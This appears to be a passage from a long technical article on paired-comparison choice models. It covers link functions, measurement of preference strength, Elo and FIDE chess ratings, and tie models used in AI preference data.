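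The same reasoning explains the composition table. Short-tailed noise gives more lopsided predictions because two moderate gaps added together exceed nearly all of the noise. Latta calls such models more "extreme" and proves that the probit is more extreme than the logistic. His ordering is only partial, and it does not rank the Laplace and Cauchy links. The Laplace prediction is slightly closer to even than the Cauchy prediction when both majorities are 60%, but clearly further from even when both are 75%.

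Student's t-distribution gives a range of links between the Cauchy and the normal. It is the Cauchy when its parameter, the degrees of freedom, equals 1, and it approaches the normal as that parameter grows. With seven degrees of freedom, it puts a 99% majority at 4.2 units, the same as the logistic.

The choice of link matters little when preferences are split almost evenly. At 60% the probit and logistic gaps differ by about 2%, and even the Laplace and linear gaps differ by only about a quarter. Near a gap of zero, any smooth link is almost a straight line, so links differ there mainly in slope, and a common unit removes most of that difference. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives the similarity of Thurstone and Bradley-Terry estimates as one reason the software offers only the Bradley-Terry family. That is a sound reason when most majorities are moderate. But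 for options that almost everyone prefers, the estimated strength depends on how often large errors occur, and moderate majorities carry little information about that.

### Fechner's principle

So far a gap has been a number that reproduces choice frequencies. To read it as *preference strength*, meaning how much more people value one option than another, takes an argument with four premises:

1. Each pair of options has a definite choice probability.
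2. If people choose A over B as often as they choose C over D, then A exceeds B in value by as much as C exceeds D.
3. Differences in value add up along a chain of options.
4. The resulting scale measures how much people value the options, and not only how consistently they choose between them.

One person's choice probabilities can be hard to measure. When Davidson and Marschak (1958) repeatedly offered people the same pair of gambles in a pilot study for *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, the participants almost always repeated their first choice, apparently because they remembered it. Nearly every probability would therefore have come out as 0 or 1. Pooling many people's choices avoids this problem, but the resulting percentage describes the group, not any one person.

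The premise that equal frequencies mean equal differences goes back to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, which Gustav Theodor Fechner founded in 1860 with *Elemente der Psychophysik*. He had people judge which of two weights was heavier and fitted normal curves to the results, as Thurstone later did. A popular version of the premise holds that all "just noticeable differences" are equal in sensation. Cattell and Fullerton objected in *The Psychophysics of Movement* that an observer has no objective criterion for picking a difference that seems just noticeable. Counting how often people notice a difference provides an objective criterion.

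Textbooks call the equality of just noticeable differences "Fechner's postulate". Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, argue that the label is misleading. Fechner derived his law, that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, in two ways, and neither used just noticeable differences. He relied on additivity, which means that the difference between a weak and a strong stimulus equals the sum of the differences along the way. Dzhafarov and Colonius regard summing very small differences as his lasting idea.

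Adding up small differences also makes a measurement less dependent on the link. If eleven handwriting specimens are ranked by quality and 55% of people choose each one over the next, the best and worst are ten times as far apart as neighbours under every link. The links differ only in how often they predict that people would choose the best over the worst in a direct comparison: 82% of the time under the Cauchy link, 83% under the Laplace, 88% under the logistic, 90% under the probit and 100% under the linear. An experimenter can therefore measure a large gap by adding up close comparisons, instead of asking people to compare two specimens so different that nearly everyone makes the same choice. Each close comparison needs many votes, because with 100 votes the standard error of the percentage is as large as the five-point margin.

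Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that the principle also requires the same amount of noise on every step, which means that all specimens must be equally hard to judge. In his example, 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, but the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first because C is harder to judge than B, and B is harder to judge than A.

Even with uniform noise, equal choice frequencies don't imply equal differences in preference when everyone makes the same choice. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". Everyone takes six cents over five, and everyone takes $5,000 over nothing, but the extra cent isn't worth as much as the $5,000. The linear link has this problem once the gap reaches 1. When A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.6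 times as large as when both frequencies are 75%, but the link predicts that A beats C 100% of the time in both cases. The logistic and probit links never quite reach 100%, so in theory they can still separate such gaps, although in a finite sample the choices look unanimous for both.

### Debreu's conditions

Fechner had a physical scale of weights to work with, and utility has none. Economists in the 1950s therefore asked when choice frequencies alone are enough to define differences in value. Davidson and Marschak call u a utility function if, for any four options,

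P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D) exactly when u_A − u_B ≥ u_C − u_D.

This definition assumes no particular link. It requires only that a larger gap always goes with a larger frequency.

A necessary condition follows from moving two terms across the inequality. If A's lead over B is at least as large as C's lead over D, then A's lead over C must be at least as large as B's lead over D. In terms of frequencies,

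if P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D), then P(A over C) ≥ P(B over D).

Davidson and Marschak call this the *quadruple condition*. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, C over D 70%, A over C 60% and B over D 65%. Since 80% is more than 70%, the condition requires people to choose A over C at least as often as B over D, but 60% is less than 65%. No utilities can fit these four figures under any strictly increasing link, even though the figures are compatible with the ranking A, C, B, D.

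Debreu proved in 1958 that the quadruple condition is sufficient if the set of options is rich enough. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) states this richness requirement, known as *solvability*. If people choose A over B at least 70% of the time and A over C at most 70% of the time, then there must be an option D such that they choose A over D exactly 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other percentage between 0 and 100. When both conditions hold, the utility function is unique apart from its zero and its unit, which is what economists mean by *cardinal* utility.

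Solvability lets an experimenter build the utility scale before knowing the link. Given options A and B, the experimenter looks for an option M such that people choose A over M exactly as often as they choose M over B. M is then halfway between A and B in utility. Repeatedly halving the intervals this way produces an evenly spaced scale. With enough suitable options, the experimenter can plot choice frequencies against distances on this scale to find the link instead of assuming one.

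Few real sets of options are that rich. Amounts of money come close, but six universities or three answers do not. Davidson and Marschak show that with only three options, a utility function requires only strong stochastic transitivity, so the frequencies constrain the spacing between utilities only loosely. In the earlier example with 75, 60 and 80 wins, if C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, the order of the frequencies allows B any value between 0 and one half. The logistic and probit fits both put B at about 0.26, but that precision comes from the assumed curve.

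Transitivity alone does not guarantee a scale when there are more options. Ryan gives an example in which the link is a straight line that stops at 75%, so no option beats another more often than that. Two options of different value can then each beat a much worse one 75% of the time, even though people prefer one of the two when comparing them directly. These frequencies are strongly transitive but violate the quadruple condition. Ryan also notes that people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, however small the difference. This is a problem for all models in which frequency depends only on the utility gap.

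### Strength measured by gambles and prices

Debreu's theorem yields a scale whose intervals match choice frequencies. It does not establish the last of the four premises, that those intervals measure how much people value things. Other definitions of preference strength do not use frequencies, and they might produce different scales.

The most common alternative in economics measures preference strength with gambles. If a person is indifferent between getting M for certain and a fair coin toss between A and B, then M's utility is halfway between theirs. This scale and the one based on choice frequencies can each exist without the other. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960) applies the same geometry to both but treats them as separate cases.

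Davidson and Marschak worked out what would have to be true for the two scales to agree. Suppose a person chooses A over B more often than C over D. On the frequency scale, A's lead over B is then larger than C's lead over D, which is the same as saying that

u_A + u_D > u_B + u_C.

If the gamble scale has the same spacing, a coin toss between A and D is worth more than one between B and C, so the person should choose it more than half the time. We can therefore test the link between frequency and strength without assuming a logistic or any other curve.

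Their experiment with 17 Stanford students tested part of this theory. Each student made 319 choices, most of them between two gambles for small sums, decided by dice with nonsense syllables on their faces. To avoid the memory problem, Davidson and Marschak never repeated a pair. They looked instead for cycles, such as choosing one gamble over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. They used a further set of choices to look for cycles among utility gaps. In each set of 76 triples, random choice would produce 19 cycles on average, and strong transitivity would produce about 10.5 under their assumptions about how the probabilities were distributed. The students averaged 10.4 cycles among gambles and 10.7 among gaps.

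These results suggest that the students' choices had a consistent structure, but Davidson and Marschak note that the frequency and gamble scales can disagree even when there are no cycles among gaps. The share of triples with cycles fell from 13.4% in the first session to 7.4% in the third. The students were probably becoming more consistent rather than changing how they valued the sums, in which case choice frequencies would overstate the change in preference strength.

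Preference strength can also be defined by *willingness to pay*. Suppose most people choose A over B when both are free. An experimenter adds a charge to A and raises it until the choices split evenly. The final charge measures how much more A is worth than B to the typical person. Gambles and prices share the advantage of using only the point where choices split evenly, at which every symmetric link gives a gap of zero.

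One could test the links by charging for the preferred option until people choose both options equally often. Suppose this takes $10 for a 75% preference. If the noise is the same for all pairs and each dollar is worth the same, a 99% preference should take about $34 under the probit link, $42 under the logistic, $56 under the Laplace and $318 under the Cauchy. If it actually took $12, either all four links would be wrong or frequency would not be a good measure of strength, since people might agree almost unanimously that A is better while caring little about the difference.

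### If strength is only a summary of choices

A sceptic can reject this whole comparison by arguing that the strength of a preference for A over B is just how often people choose A. Thurstone leaned towards this view when he called his scale an artificial construct. If the sceptic is right, the 75% is the only fact about the pair, and 1.10 on the logistic scale and 0.67 on the probit scale are two ways of writing it, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A link can still fit badly by predicting the wrong frequency for A over C, but it cannot give the wrong strength, because strength is not a separate quantity from choice frequency.

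For a single pair this is hard to dispute, but with many options, bad fit and misstatement become difficult to separate. Suppose the noise is Cauchy, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. A then beats C 85.2% of the time. If one unit is the gap that produces a 75% choice rate, an analyst who applies the logistic link to the last figure alone will report a gap of 1.6 units between A and C, although the two steps add up to 2. That is an error even if strength consists only of choice frequencies, provided it is supposed to summarise all of them on one scale. The sceptic can reply that this is what bad fit means, in which case the disagreement is mostly about words.

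The choice of link matters in practice when someone uses the preference strengths for a purpose other than predicting choices. Suppose a town must choose between an old and a new bus timetable for three routes with equal numbers of passengers. On one route 99% prefer the new timetable, and on each of the other two 90% prefer the old one. The town adds up the preference strengths for each timetable and adopts the one with the larger total. In the units of the table above, the probit link gives totals of 3.45 for the new timetable and 3.80 for the old one, so the old one wins. The logistic link gives 4.18 for the new timetable and 4.00 for the old one, so the new one wins. Under the linear link, which amounts to counting votes, the old timetable wins clearly, while under the Cauchy link the new one wins by more than 25 units.

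The sceptic can also consistently reply that the sum is meaningless, because frequencies only describe how people choose within each pair and give the town no basis for weighing one route's gap against another's. But the town must still decide, and if it rejects the sum, it needs some other measure of how much the passengers care, such as the extra fare they would pay for their preferred timetable.

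## Whether data can tell the links apart, from small experiments to chess

In the timetable example, the probit and logistic links led the town to opposite decisions. The town could in principle collect more data to see which link fits better, but their predictions differ so slightly that most experiments are far too small to tell them apart. Chess provides millions of results, but players' ratings are estimates, and errors in them can change the observed curve more than switching links would.

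### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose the noise is normal, and an analyst wants to show that the logistic link is wrong. People choose A over B as often as they choose B over C. By the composition rule, the logistic link requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, so the analyst estimates all three and tests whether the equality holds. With n comparisons of a pair and a choice probability of p, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). For an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy at the 5% significance level, n must be large enough that the discrepancy is about 2.8 times its standard error.

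| A over B, and B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, probit | Comparisons needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | about 2,000,000 |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | about 10,000 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | about 2,300 |

In Cattelan's example, 303 students compared universities, so each pair was compared at most 303 times. Even the most favourable row requires far more comparisons than that.

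Lopsided pairs make the test easier, but the result then depends on a few rare choices. In 2,300 comparisons between A and C, C would win about 28 times under the logistic link and 12 times under the probit. If one answer in a hundred is a lapse, given without regard to the options, C's expected wins under the probit rise to about 23, so a little inattention can make normal noise look logistic.

Hamilton and colleagues cite two papers for their claim that the two models usually fit alike, one by E. A. Chambers and D. R. Cox (1967) and one by Hal Stern (1992). Giles (2016) describes the first in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*. Neither model is a special case of the other, so an analyst cannot use the ordinary test of whether a larger model fits significantly better than a smaller one inside it. Chambers and Cox therefore took the logistic model as their hypothesis and looked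 for the test most likely to detect a probit alternative, then did the same with the models swapped. In their simulations, both tests needed fairly large samples to have much chance of detecting the alternative.

Giles also summarises a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi, who compared five criteria for picking the better model. None of the criteria worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. When one outcome was much more common, Akaike's information criterion and the deviance information criterion, which both reward good fit and penalise complexity, worked well, but only with at least 1,000 observations. That is fewer than in the table above, but picking the model with the better score takes less evidence than rejecting the other one at the 5% level.

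### Stern's family of models

The similarity has a mathematical explanation. In *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, Stern (1990) starts from a contest between two sides that score points at random, each at its own steady rate. The first to reach r points wins. The time a side needs to do so follows a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on r.

If r is 1, the first point decides the contest. This is the race between two alarm clocks that produced the logistic link, so the model is Bradley-Terry. As r grows, each side's total time is the sum of more independent waits and gets closer to a normal distribution, so the model approaches Thurstone's.

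Predictions vary little across the whole range between the two models. In the example with two 75% majorities, A beats C 90.0% of the time when a single point decides the contest, 90.5% when the first to two points wins, 90.7% when the first to three wins, and 91.1% in the limit. An analyst estimating r from choices would have to measure differences of a few tenths of a percentage point.

Stern's later paper is titled *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), where "linear" means that the choice probability depends only on the utility gap, whatever the shape of the link. Mark Glickman, who developed the Glicko rating system, summarises its answer in a guide to chess ratings, quoted at length by clp, a contributor to a statistics forum. He says it makes virtually no difference whether one assumes logistic or normal noise. That conclusion concerns how well the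 models fit the data, not how large a utility gap they infer from a 99% preference.

### Elo's two curves

Chess players meet opponents of very different strength, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) has millions of results on file. Its rating system comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor who chaired the committee that revised the American ratings from 1959. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game, normally distributed around an average with a standard deviation of 200 points. American players already divided themselves into classes 200 points wide, and he kept that width as his unit.

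This is Thurstone's Case V with players in place of handwriting specimens. The difference between two performances has a standard deviation of 200√2, or about 283 points, so for a rating gap of D

expected score = Φ(D/283).

Chess statisticians speak of an expected score, not a probability of winning, because a draw counts as half a win. The logistic version, which Elo also worked out, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

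A 400-point advantage therefore means odds of ten to one, and one unit on the logistic scale used so far equals about 174 rating points. The two curves agree at 200 points almost by construction. The normal curve gives odds of 3.170 there, and the logistic formula gives √10, or 3.162.

| Rating gap | Normal curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.8% | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 92.1% | 90.9% |
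| 600 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| 800 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The curves differ most, by 1.5 percentage points, at a rating gap of about 500 points. According to *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, Elo approximated 200√2 as 2000/7, or about 286, which changes the percentages by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

FIDE uses the normal curve, in the form of a table, and the US Chess Federation uses the logistic formula, though specialists disagree about FIDE. In the passage that clp quotes, Glickman says that both federations use the logistic, most likely because its mathematics is easier to handle. But clp points out that FIDE's 2022 regulations still contain Elo's original table, which he calculated from the normal curve. The table's figures match that curve: a player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of 92%, where a logistic table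 would give 91%.

FIDE also had a *400-point rule*, which counted any larger rating gap as 400 points, so no expected score from the table could be above 92% or below 8%. The limit was 350 points until about 2009, and it was originally meant to encourage grandmasters to enter open tournaments, where they meet much weaker opponents. A player who is really 800 points stronger scores about 99%, and so gains rating points under the rule just by playing as well as usual.

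After each event, the federation adjusts a player's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

K controls how quickly ratings change; FIDE sets it at 40 for new players and 10 for the best established ones. Elo thought that correcting the ratings made the exact curve unimportant, because players who score better than their rating predicts will gain points until the predictions match their results. But the correction also makes the curve harder to test, because the ratings have adapted to the table for years and so are not an independent measure of strength.

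### How favourites actually score

The statistician Jeff Sonas, who has advised FIDE on ratings for decades, is the most persistent critic of its table. In *The Sonas Rating Formula* (2002), he examined 266,000 games from 1994 to 2001 and found that higher-rated players consistently scored less than the table predicted. For a player rated 100 points above the opponent, the table predicted a score of 64%, but the results pointed to a little over 61%. Sonas proposed replacing Elo's curve with a straight line, which fitted the games better.

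Nine years later, Sonas had data on 1.54 million games, nearly all the games FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) reports that favourites again scored less than Elo's formula predicted. They scored 76% instead of 80% with a 240-point advantage, and 70% instead of 73% with a 180-point advantage. But a straight line no longer fitted the results. They followed an S-shaped curve, which closely matched Elo's once Sonas multiplied every rating gap by 5/6 and ignored the 400-point rule. When he kept only games in which both players were rated at least 2200, discarding more than 80% of the data, a straight line fitted again. He concluded that his earlier dataset was misleading because it covered only the strongest players.

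Multiplying every gap by 5/6 is the same as raising the noise scale by a fifth, from 283 points to about 339. So the main fault Sonas found in 2011 was in the curve's scale rather than its shape. His figures for single rating gaps don't show which of Elo's two curves, the normal or the logistic, fits better. Favourites scored 88.2% in the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points and 87.4% in the 789 games with a gap of 401. After the 5/6 adjustment, the normal curve predicts 88.1% for gaps of this size and the logistic curve 87.2%.

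By the end of the decade the prediction errors were much larger. Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, found 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 in which a player rated in the 1900s met one rated in the 1400s. The table and the 400-point rule together predicted a score of 92% for the stronger player, who actually scored 86.6%. Chance cannot explain the difference, because with so many games the standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point.

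Switching from one of Elo's curves to the other would barely reduce this error. The typical gap in these games is about 500 rating points. Without the 400-point rule, the normal curve predicts that the favourite will score 96.1% at that gap, and the logistic curve predicts 94.7%. The favourites scored at least eight percentage points below both predictions, which differ by only 1.4 points.

A better test allows each link its own noise scale. Players rated in the 1900s scored 68.3% against opponents rated from 1600 to 1899, who were on average about 200 points weaker. The next table lists the scores that each of the five links from the previous section predicts against even weaker opponents, once its noise scale is set to match that 68.3%. The predictions use the middle of each rating band as its typical rating.

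| Opponents' ratings | Gap | Actual score | Linear | Probit | Logistic | Laplace | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400s | 500 | 86.6% | 95.8% | 88.3% | 87.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| 1100s | 800 | 96% | 100% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 88.3% |
| 1000s | 900 | 97% | 100% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 89.5% |

Here the data do separate the links. The linear link greatly overestimates the favourites, and the Laplace and Cauchy links greatly underestimate them. The logistic predictions are all within a percentage point of the actual scores, while the probit predictions are one to two points too high. If the ratings were exact, this would be good evidence for the logistic link over the probit.

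### How rating errors flatten the curve

The ratings are not exact, and Sonas suspected in 2002 that their uncertainty caused the problem. Suppose each published rating equals the player's true strength plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The gap between two published ratings then contains an error with variance 2s². Suppose also that the true gaps between opponents are normally distributed around zero with variance V.

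A large published gap is likely to be partly luck, with the favourite's rating too high or the underdog's too low. For a published gap of D, the true gap is therefore on average only λD, where

λ = V / (V + 2s²).

The true gap also varies around this average with variance 2s²λ. To the players' opponents this is indistinguishable from more noise in their performance, so it adds to the 283² that Elo assumed. The expected score becomes

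Φ( λD / √(283² + 2s²λ) ).

Both changes pull the expected score towards 50%. Suppose s is 75 points and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 300. Then λ is 0.889, and the square root is 300. A favourite with a published advantage of 200 points scores 72.3% instead of 76.0%, and one with an advantage of 400 points scores 88.2% instead of 92.1%. The effect is the same as multiplying every gap by 0.84, which is very close to the 5/6 that Sonas found in 2011. The inputs are made up, so the match doesn't prove that rating errors caused the shortfall, but it shows that moderate errors would be enough to cause it.

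If every player's rating has the same amount of error, the curve keeps its normal shape and only its scale changes. Real ratings differ in accuracy, since a newcomer's rating may rest on a handful of games and a veteran's on thousands. Suppose the noise in every game is normal, and the published gaps are exact in half of all games, while in the other half errors effectively multiply the gap by 0.6. Favourites then score 71.2% overall with a 200-point advantage and 97.6% with an 800-point advantage.

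A single normal curve matched to the first figure would predict 98.7% for the second, and a logistic curve would predict 97.4%. The logistic fits much better, although the example contains no logistic noise. Mixing accurate and inaccurate ratings produces heavier tails than either group has alone. The same mixing could explain why the logistic did better in the table of players in the 1900s, so those games don't establish that chess performances have logistic noise.

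One can avoid rating error by studying contests in which the true strengths are known. Chan (2011), in *Prediction Accuracy of Linear Models for Paired Comparisons in Sports*, compared the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models on three simple theoretical games that imitate real sports. In each game, a formula gives the exact probability of winning from the players' strengths, so one can measure each link's error directly, but only for these invented games. Finding out which link suits chess still requires data from chess.

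### Changes in the player pool

The formula above assumes that rating errors are random, so a rating is as likely to be too high as too low. But low ratings often belong to children who are improving faster than their ratings rise. When an adult with a stable rating plays such a child, the adult appears to be a heavy favourite but scores less than the table predicts. Many such games would flatten the curve even if every adult's rating were perfect.

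The pandemic made this worse by stopping official games while young players kept practising online. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, gives the example of Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player who entered a Spanish tournament in 2023 with a rating of 1845. The blog's formula for the growth of young players put her real strength at 2398, and an alternative version at 2224. Whatever the result, each master who played her ended up with about five fewer rating points than if her rating had been a fair estimate of her strength.

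For a tournament at Biel that July, the same formula raised the ratings of 54 of the 98 players, bringing the field's average to 2408. An independent estimate, based on how well the players' moves matched those of strong chess programs, was 2383. The formula's errors for individual players may be much larger, but the two averages are close enough to suggest that many official ratings were hundreds of points too low.

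The 400-point rule may also have distorted the ratings. A reader commenting on Sonas's 2011 article argued that strong players who regularly beat much weaker ones at a rate above 92% collect points they haven't earned. With their ratings inflated, they would then fall short of the table's predictions in games with moderate rating gaps, where the rule does not apply. The reader thought ratings would have to be calculated without the rule before anyone could conclude that further adjustment was necessary.

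Chess programs are a useful contrast with human players because a given version doesn't learn or age. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg first tested the logistic formula on about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000. Playing White was worth about 35 rating points. Favourites again scored slightly less than predicted, and the shortfall grew by about 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the rating gap.

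Berg then repeated the analysis with nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2900. This time the stronger player scored more than the formula predicted, whereas stronger humans had scored less. A program rated 3400 that plays White against one rated 3200 performs as if it had another 119 rating points, and playing White accounts for only about 39 of them. If the human shortfall arose because the link didn't suit the rules of chess, we would expect programs to show it too. However, the programs have a separate rating list, and compressed ratings on that list would produce the same reversal. Even so, the direction of the error seems to depend on the pool of players and how it is rated, not only on the game.

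The quality of players' moves gives another check that does not rely on game results. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* reports that the share of moves matching a strong program's first choice rises roughly in a straight line between ratings of about 1600 and 2700. Below that range the trend bends, and the lowest-rated players choose the program's move more often than the line predicts. Ratings of 1000 would have to be raised by close to 400 points to fit the line for players above 2000. A different measure of move quality suggested about 335. This is evidence that the rating scale was stretched at the bottom, although it assumes that move quality should rise in a straight line with strength.

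### FIDE's 2024 compression

Sonas had argued in 2020 that a new table would not solve the problem. If FIDE predicted lower scores for favourites, those players would beat the predictions more easily and gain points. The ratings would then spread out further until favourites again scored below the predictions. In 2023 he and FIDE proposed changing the ratings and keeping the table.

FIDE did so on 1 March 2024. For every player rated between 1000 and 2000, it applied the formula

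new rating = 0.6 × old rating + 800.

The compression raised a rating of 1000 to 1400 and 1500 to 1700, and left 2000 unchanged. A player at 1950 moved to 1970 and one at 1450 moved to 1670, so the gap between them fell from 500 points to 300. For a 300-point gap, the normal curve predicts a score of 85.6% and the logistic curve 84.9%. The favourites in the 22,150 games scored 86.6%, so the compression removes most of the prediction error without changing the link function.

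Sonas also simulated the full proposal, which included new rules for beginners, on games from 2017 to 2019. According to *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, it would have eliminated almost all of the discrepancies, leaving about as much as Glickman had found after allowing for uncertainty in the ratings. According to the blog, it was less certain that the same correction would suit the period after the pandemic. In games from 2021 to 2023, favourites scored as much as 15 percentage points below expectation, and much of that shortfall was due to young players' outdated ratings, which a uniform compression does not correct.

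*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024), published nine months after the change, suggests that the distortion had been growing for years. Milvang used 7.67 million games played between January 2016 and April 2023. These games predate the compression, so he had to rescale the ratings himself. A single factor of 0.6 did not suit the whole period, so he used one that fell steadily from about 0.67 at the start to 0.57 at the end. If that trend continued, the right factor for March 2024 would have been about 0.55, which would mean FIDE's correction was slightly too weak when it took effect. The compression also doesn't remove the causes of the stretching, so the gaps may widen again as new players join and improve.

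Milvang used his rescaled ratings to fit one logistic curve to the probability that White wins and another to the probability that Black wins. For two players whose ratings average 2000 and who each play White half the time, his model gives the favourite an expected score of 74.9% at a gap of 200 points and 90.5% at a gap of 400. Elo's normal and logistic curves both give 76.0% at 200 points, so the choice between them can't explain why the favourite still scores less than that. When both are rescaled to pass through 74.9% at 200 points, the normal curve gives 91.0% at 400 points and the logistic gives 89.9%. Milvang's 90.5% is about halfway between them, even though he built his model from logistic curves.

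## Indifference, ties and forced choices

Many chess games end in a draw, so Milvang needed one curve for White's wins and another for Black's. People who compare AI answers may also find neither better, but many surveys and training datasets require a choice anyway. If people with no preference choose at random, their votes move the split towards 50%, and the link function converts that into a smaller utility gap.

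### Three reasons for an even split

Suppose a travel company asks people to choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea at the same price, and exactly half choose each. Any symmetric link gives the two trips equal utility, which may be right. But one trip may be slightly better, by too little for anyone to notice. Or people may be unable to compare the trips: each is better in its own way, they can't weigh one against the other, and they pick arbitrarily. (Two groups with firm and opposite preferences would produce the same split.)

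Philosophers use a *small-improvement test* to tell equal value from incomparability. Suppose the company takes $20 off the mountain trip and asks again. If the trips were equal in value, the mountain trip is now better, and more people should choose it. If people can't compare mountains with sea, the discount won't decide the choice and they will still split evenly, even though they would all take the discounted mountain trip over the same trip at full price.

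People may also still split evenly after the discount because the difference between the trips is too small to notice. Suppose the sea trip was originally better by almost enough to notice, and the discount is only just large enough to notice. The mountain trip then moves ahead, but by too little for people to tell. A second discount of the same size rules out this explanation, because it puts the mountain trip ahead by enough to notice. If people still split evenly, they probably can't compare the trips.

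Under a smooth link such as the logistic, any improvement to an option, however small, raises its share of choices, and the effect is largest when the split is even. An improvement worth 0.1 on the logistic scale raises an option's share from 50% to 52.5%, but from 90% to only 90.9%. By the standard used earlier for comparing links, an experimenter needs about 3,100 choices to tell 52.5% from an even split.

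Noise can therefore look like incomparability. Two versions of the mountain trip share nearly all their errors, so almost everyone takes the cheaper one, but a mountain trip and a sea trip share far fewer. If the noise between them is normal with a standard deviation of $300, a $20 discount moves the split from 50% to only 52.7%, a change too small to detect in a survey of a few hundred people. A large enough discount attracts most people in either case. With noise alone, however, the split starts to move at once, whereas incomparability keeps it at 50% until the discount reaches some minimum. If that minimum varies from person to person, this difference is also harder to see in pooled data.

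### Semiorders and just-noticeable differences

A *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. A person may prefer coffee with one spoonful of sugar to coffee with five but be unable to taste one extra grain. If a row of cups goes from one spoonful to five, one grain at a time, this person is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the last. Equal utility can't describe this kind of indifference, because if neighbouring cups had equal utility, the first and last cups would too.

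In 1956, three years before his Choice Axiom, Luce described such preferences with what he called a *semiorder*. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, gives two conditions that define one:

1. If a person clearly prefers A to B and C to D, they must also clearly prefer A to D or C to B.
2. If a person clearly prefers A to B and B to C, then any further option D must be clearly worse than A or clearly better than C.

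The second condition is the test with two discounts. Let A be the mountain trip with both discounts, B the trip with one, C the trip at full price, and D the week by the sea. Someone who has no clear preference between A and D, and none between C and D, violates the condition, so a limited ability to notice differences can't explain their indifference.

Horan points out that a semiorder leaves open how people choose between options they can't tell apart. If they toss a coin, the probability of choosing the better option stays at 50% until the utility gap reaches the threshold, then jumps to 100%. This link is flat around a utility gap of zero, where the logistic curve is steepest.

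In Horan's own model, the person first eliminates every option that is clearly worse than another, then chooses among the rest by Luce's rule. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and the person eliminates an option when another is more than twice as strong. They choose A over B 62.5% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, as Luce's rule predicts. But they always choose A over C, where Luce's rule predicts 71.4%. The curve is logistic near zero and flat only at the extremes. A threshold therefore makes the curve flat at zero only if people choose at random below the threshold.

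### Models that allow ties

An experimenter can also let people answer that neither option is better. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a model for such data in 1967, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain and apply to AI training. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge forms a noisy impression of the difference between two items, and declares a tie if the impression is smaller than a "threshold of sensory perception", α. With F as the logistic link,

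P(A wins) = F(u_A − u_B − α) and P(B wins) = F(u_B − u_A − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In terms of Zermelo's strengths π, with θ = e^α,

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_A π_B ÷ [(π_A + θπ_B)(π_B + θπ_A)].

When θ is 1, ties never occur and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal items tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so they tie half the time when θ is 3.

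Roger Davidson (not the Davidson who worked with Marschak) objected in 1970 that this model breaks Luce's rule, under which A's wins and B's wins should be in the ratio π_A to π_B. He kept that ratio and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(A wins) = π_A ÷ [π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B)],

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) ÷ [π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B)].

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Among the votes that aren't ties, the model is exactly Bradley-Terry, whatever ν is.

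The normal counterpart of Rao and Kupper's model is best known from TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers published in 2006 for matching players of online games. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give its formula:

P(A wins) = Φ((r_A − r_B − ε) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Here r is a player's rating, β is the standard deviation of one player's performance in a game, and σ measures how uncertain the rating is. The game is a draw if the two performances differ by less than the *draw margin* ε.

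### One score, several gaps

Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Forty prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 call it a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 65%. With a second pair of answers, 65 people prefer the first, 35 prefer the other and nobody calls it a tie, so the first answer also scores 65%. The table gives the utility gap for each pair, with the tie parameter fitted to each pair separately.

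| Treatment of ties | 40 wins, 50 ties, 10 losses | 65 wins, 35 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each, logistic link | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Davidson | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| Dropped, logistic link | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| Draw margin, probit link | 0.51 | 0.39 |

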